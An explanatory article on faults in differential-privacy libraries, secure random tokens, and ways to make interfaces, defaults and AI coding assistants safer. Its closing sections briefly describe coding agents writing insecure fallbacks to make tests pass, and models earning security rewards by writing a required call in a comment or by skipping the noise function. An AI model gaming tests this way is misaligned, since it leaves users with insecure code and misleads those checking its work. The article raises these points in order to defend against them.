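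The mistake in Diffprivlib's linear regression looks like a copying error. The code should calculate sensitivity by squaring whichever of a column's two limits has the larger absolute value, but it uses the lower limit twice. For ages between 0 and 100, it calculates 0 instead of 10,000 and so adds no noise to that part of the result.

JAM scores each possible measurement by subtracting one error from another. Changing one person's record can move each error by 2 in opposite directions, so the score's sensitivity is 4. The original research code used 4. Human developers apparently introduced the mistake, and lost the guarantee, when they moved the algorithm into Private-PGM.

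Opacus has a subtler problem in how it rounds the expected batch size. With 10,000 patients and 100 batches, the expected size is 100. If one patient is removed, it becomes 99.99, which Opacus rounds down to 99. Opacus divides each noisy total by this number, so one patient changes the scale of every update by about 1 percent, and by more in smaller datasets. Cebere had already reported a similar problem to the Opacus project in 2022.

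The total of 13 seems to include the fault in SmartNoise SQL, which doesn't weaken anyone's privacy. SmartNoise SQL's accountant uses 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). At δ = 10^−6, this makes one term about 270 times too large, so the accountant falls back on more cautious formulas and reports a higher ε than necessary. Cebere and colleagues point out that the tool can find mistakes that waste privacy budget as well as those that break a guarantee.

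They also tried infinite values and NaN ("not a number"). Checking whether NaN is above or below a number always returns false, so a program that checks for bills above $1,000 or below $0 lets NaN through, and the total becomes NaN too. Anyone who sees that total learns that the file contains an invalid record. Of the libraries tested, only Google's consistently handled such inputs properly.

Erb and Fitzsimons report that the audits took only a few days, although the testers had no inside knowledge of the libraries. They also report that several of the libraries' developers have since agreed to run the tests regularly. The audits probably missed some faults, because the researchers stopped examining each implementation once they found a problem.

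Re:cord-play can show that a program has a fault, but it can't prove that there are none. Each test covers one pair of datasets and one path through the program. If an error occurs only when a file contains a negative bill, a test without negative bills won't reveal it. The tool also wouldn't detect a program that shuffles its training records but reports the ε for Poisson subsampling. If the neighbouring dataset replaces one patient with a blank record, every batch can stay within its declared sensitivity even though the accountant's formula is wrong for shuffled batches.

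Replaying a run also requires controlling the random numbers, which a secure generator is meant to prevent. A tester can use a generator with a fixed seed during the test, but has to remove it before release.

Language models can also review privacy code, though even GPT-5.5 approved about a tenth of the faulty algorithms in DPrivBench. A model could suggest which datasets to try, and Re:cord-play could then test whether the suspected fault is real.

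### Interfaces that are hard to misuse

A well-designed interface can prevent mistakes that a check would only find afterward, by making the secure method the easiest one to use. Python's `secrets` module has no function for setting a seed, so a programmer can't accidentally make its tokens repeat. `hmac.compare_digest` replaces a hand-written comparison loop with one call. It accepts text only if every character is ASCII and otherwise raises an error, so programmers have to convert text with accented letters to bytes first.

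But nothing forces a programmer to choose these functions over `random` and `==`. The clinic could go further and give its tokens a type of their own:

```python
class ResetToken:
    def __init__(self, text):
        self._value = text.encode()

    @classmethod
    def new(cls):
        return cls(secrets.token_hex(16))

    def __eq__(self, other):
        return (isinstance(other, ResetToken)
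                and hmac.compare_digest(self._value, other._value))
```

Now `ResetToken(sent) == stored` runs in constant time when `stored` is also a `ResetToken`. A programmer or coding agent who writes `==` out of habit gets the secure comparison. Someone could still remove the protection by simplifying the class, so the class needs a comment that explains its purpose.

For differential privacy, libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics provide a limited set of tested operations and calculate the sensitivity as the programmer combines them. To compute a private total of hospital bills in OpenDP, a programmer must first limit each bill to a stated range. The library's sum function rejects data without this step, so the programmer cannot declare a limit and never apply it. Tumult Analytics also requires the programmer to choose what counts as a neighbouring dataset, a frequent source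 of confusion in the libraries that Cebere and colleagues audited.

The audit found no faults in the parts of OpenDP that it covered. That is encouraging but not a fair test of the design, since several libraries without that design also passed. The audit also left out Tumult Analytics, because Re:cord-play can't yet handle programs that run on many computers. Switching to a library with this design can mean rewriting much of an existing program. Specialised languages such as Fuzz and Duet prove that a program is private before it runs, but few teams use them because they would have to rewrite their code in an unfamiliar language.

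Cebere and colleagues suggest a measure that takes less work for existing programs. Programmers can clip and otherwise prepare all private data in one place, pass only the prepared data to the part that adds noise, and do everything else afterwards. In SmartNoise, this separation would have prevented the covariance function from accessing the raw data.

### Safe defaults and clear failures

A programming language can protect programmers who don't think about which random number generator they use. In version 1.22, released in February 2024, Go switched the ordinary random functions in its `math/rand` package to ChaCha8, a generator built from a cipher, except when the program sets a seed. A programmer who mistakenly uses `math/rand` for reset tokens is therefore much less likely to create predictable ones.

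The mistake is easy to make because `math/rand` and Go's secure package, `crypto/rand`, have similar names, and both had a function called `Read`. At least one developer found they had been making keys with `math/rand`. Go's developers still recommend `crypto/rand` for secrets, and a program that sets its own seed for `math/rand` still gets predictable numbers. Because Gosec matches function calls, some of the 2,517 warnings reported above may concern calls whose output is no longer predictable in newer versions of Go.

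When a secure method is unavailable, the safe default is for the program to stop. Since version 1.24, Go's `crypto/rand` ends the program if the operating system can't supply secure random numbers. Before that, it returned an error, which a programmer could ignore. Privacy libraries can likewise stop instead of publishing a result when the noise scale is zero or the privacy budget has run out. In Synthcity, all the noise was silently lost, and a one-line check for zero would have raised an error instead.

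A coding agent may also respond to an error by writing a fallback, especially if its task is to make the tests pass. Developers should therefore explain in the error message what is at stake. "No secure random source: do not use `random` for reset tokens" gives an agent more guidance than "function unavailable". This advice is easy to follow, but it is based on reasoning rather than a measured effect.

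### Instructions and training for AI models

In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a guide to writing security instructions for AI coding assistants. Users can save such instructions in a file that the assistant reads before each task. One suggested instruction is to use constant-time comparison where timing differences could reveal sensitive information. This instruction is more specific than the one-sentence reminder that nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's joint pass rate, but there appears to be no published measurement of its effect.

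The clinic could add instructions for its own project:

```text
In the accounts folder, use secrets, never random.
Compare tokens with hmac.compare_digest.
If either is unavailable, stop and tell me. Do not write a fallback.
```

These lines also make an implied requirement explicit, so an assistant that uses `random` anyway has clearly broken an instruction. A scanner can enforce the first line automatically.

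OpenSSF also recommends having the assistant review and improve its own code, but this can break working programs. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini rewrote its programs in an experiment by Patir and colleagues, so many stopped working that its joint pass rate fell from 60.5 to about 57 percent. A safer procedure would keep the original program, run the functional tests again after each security fix, and show the user any fix that makes a test fail.

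Developers of AI models can try to make reminders unnecessary by rewarding security during training. If a solution earns a reward only when it passes both functional and security tests, code that generates a reset token with `random` no longer earns as much as code that uses `secrets`. Results so far are mixed. PurpCodeRL, which was trained in this general way, did worse than the original model on short tasks and only slightly better on web applications in the earlier comparison. Its training also covered refusing to help with cyberattacks, which may have affected the results.

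Such training depends on the quality of the tests. If a security test only searches for `secrets.token_hex`, a model can earn the reward by writing it in a comment, and training will make that behaviour more common. A black-box privacy audit with too few runs would sometimes reward a program that adds too little noise. Re:cord-play is fast enough to use in a reward, but without a check on the published value, a model could pass by never calling a noise function.
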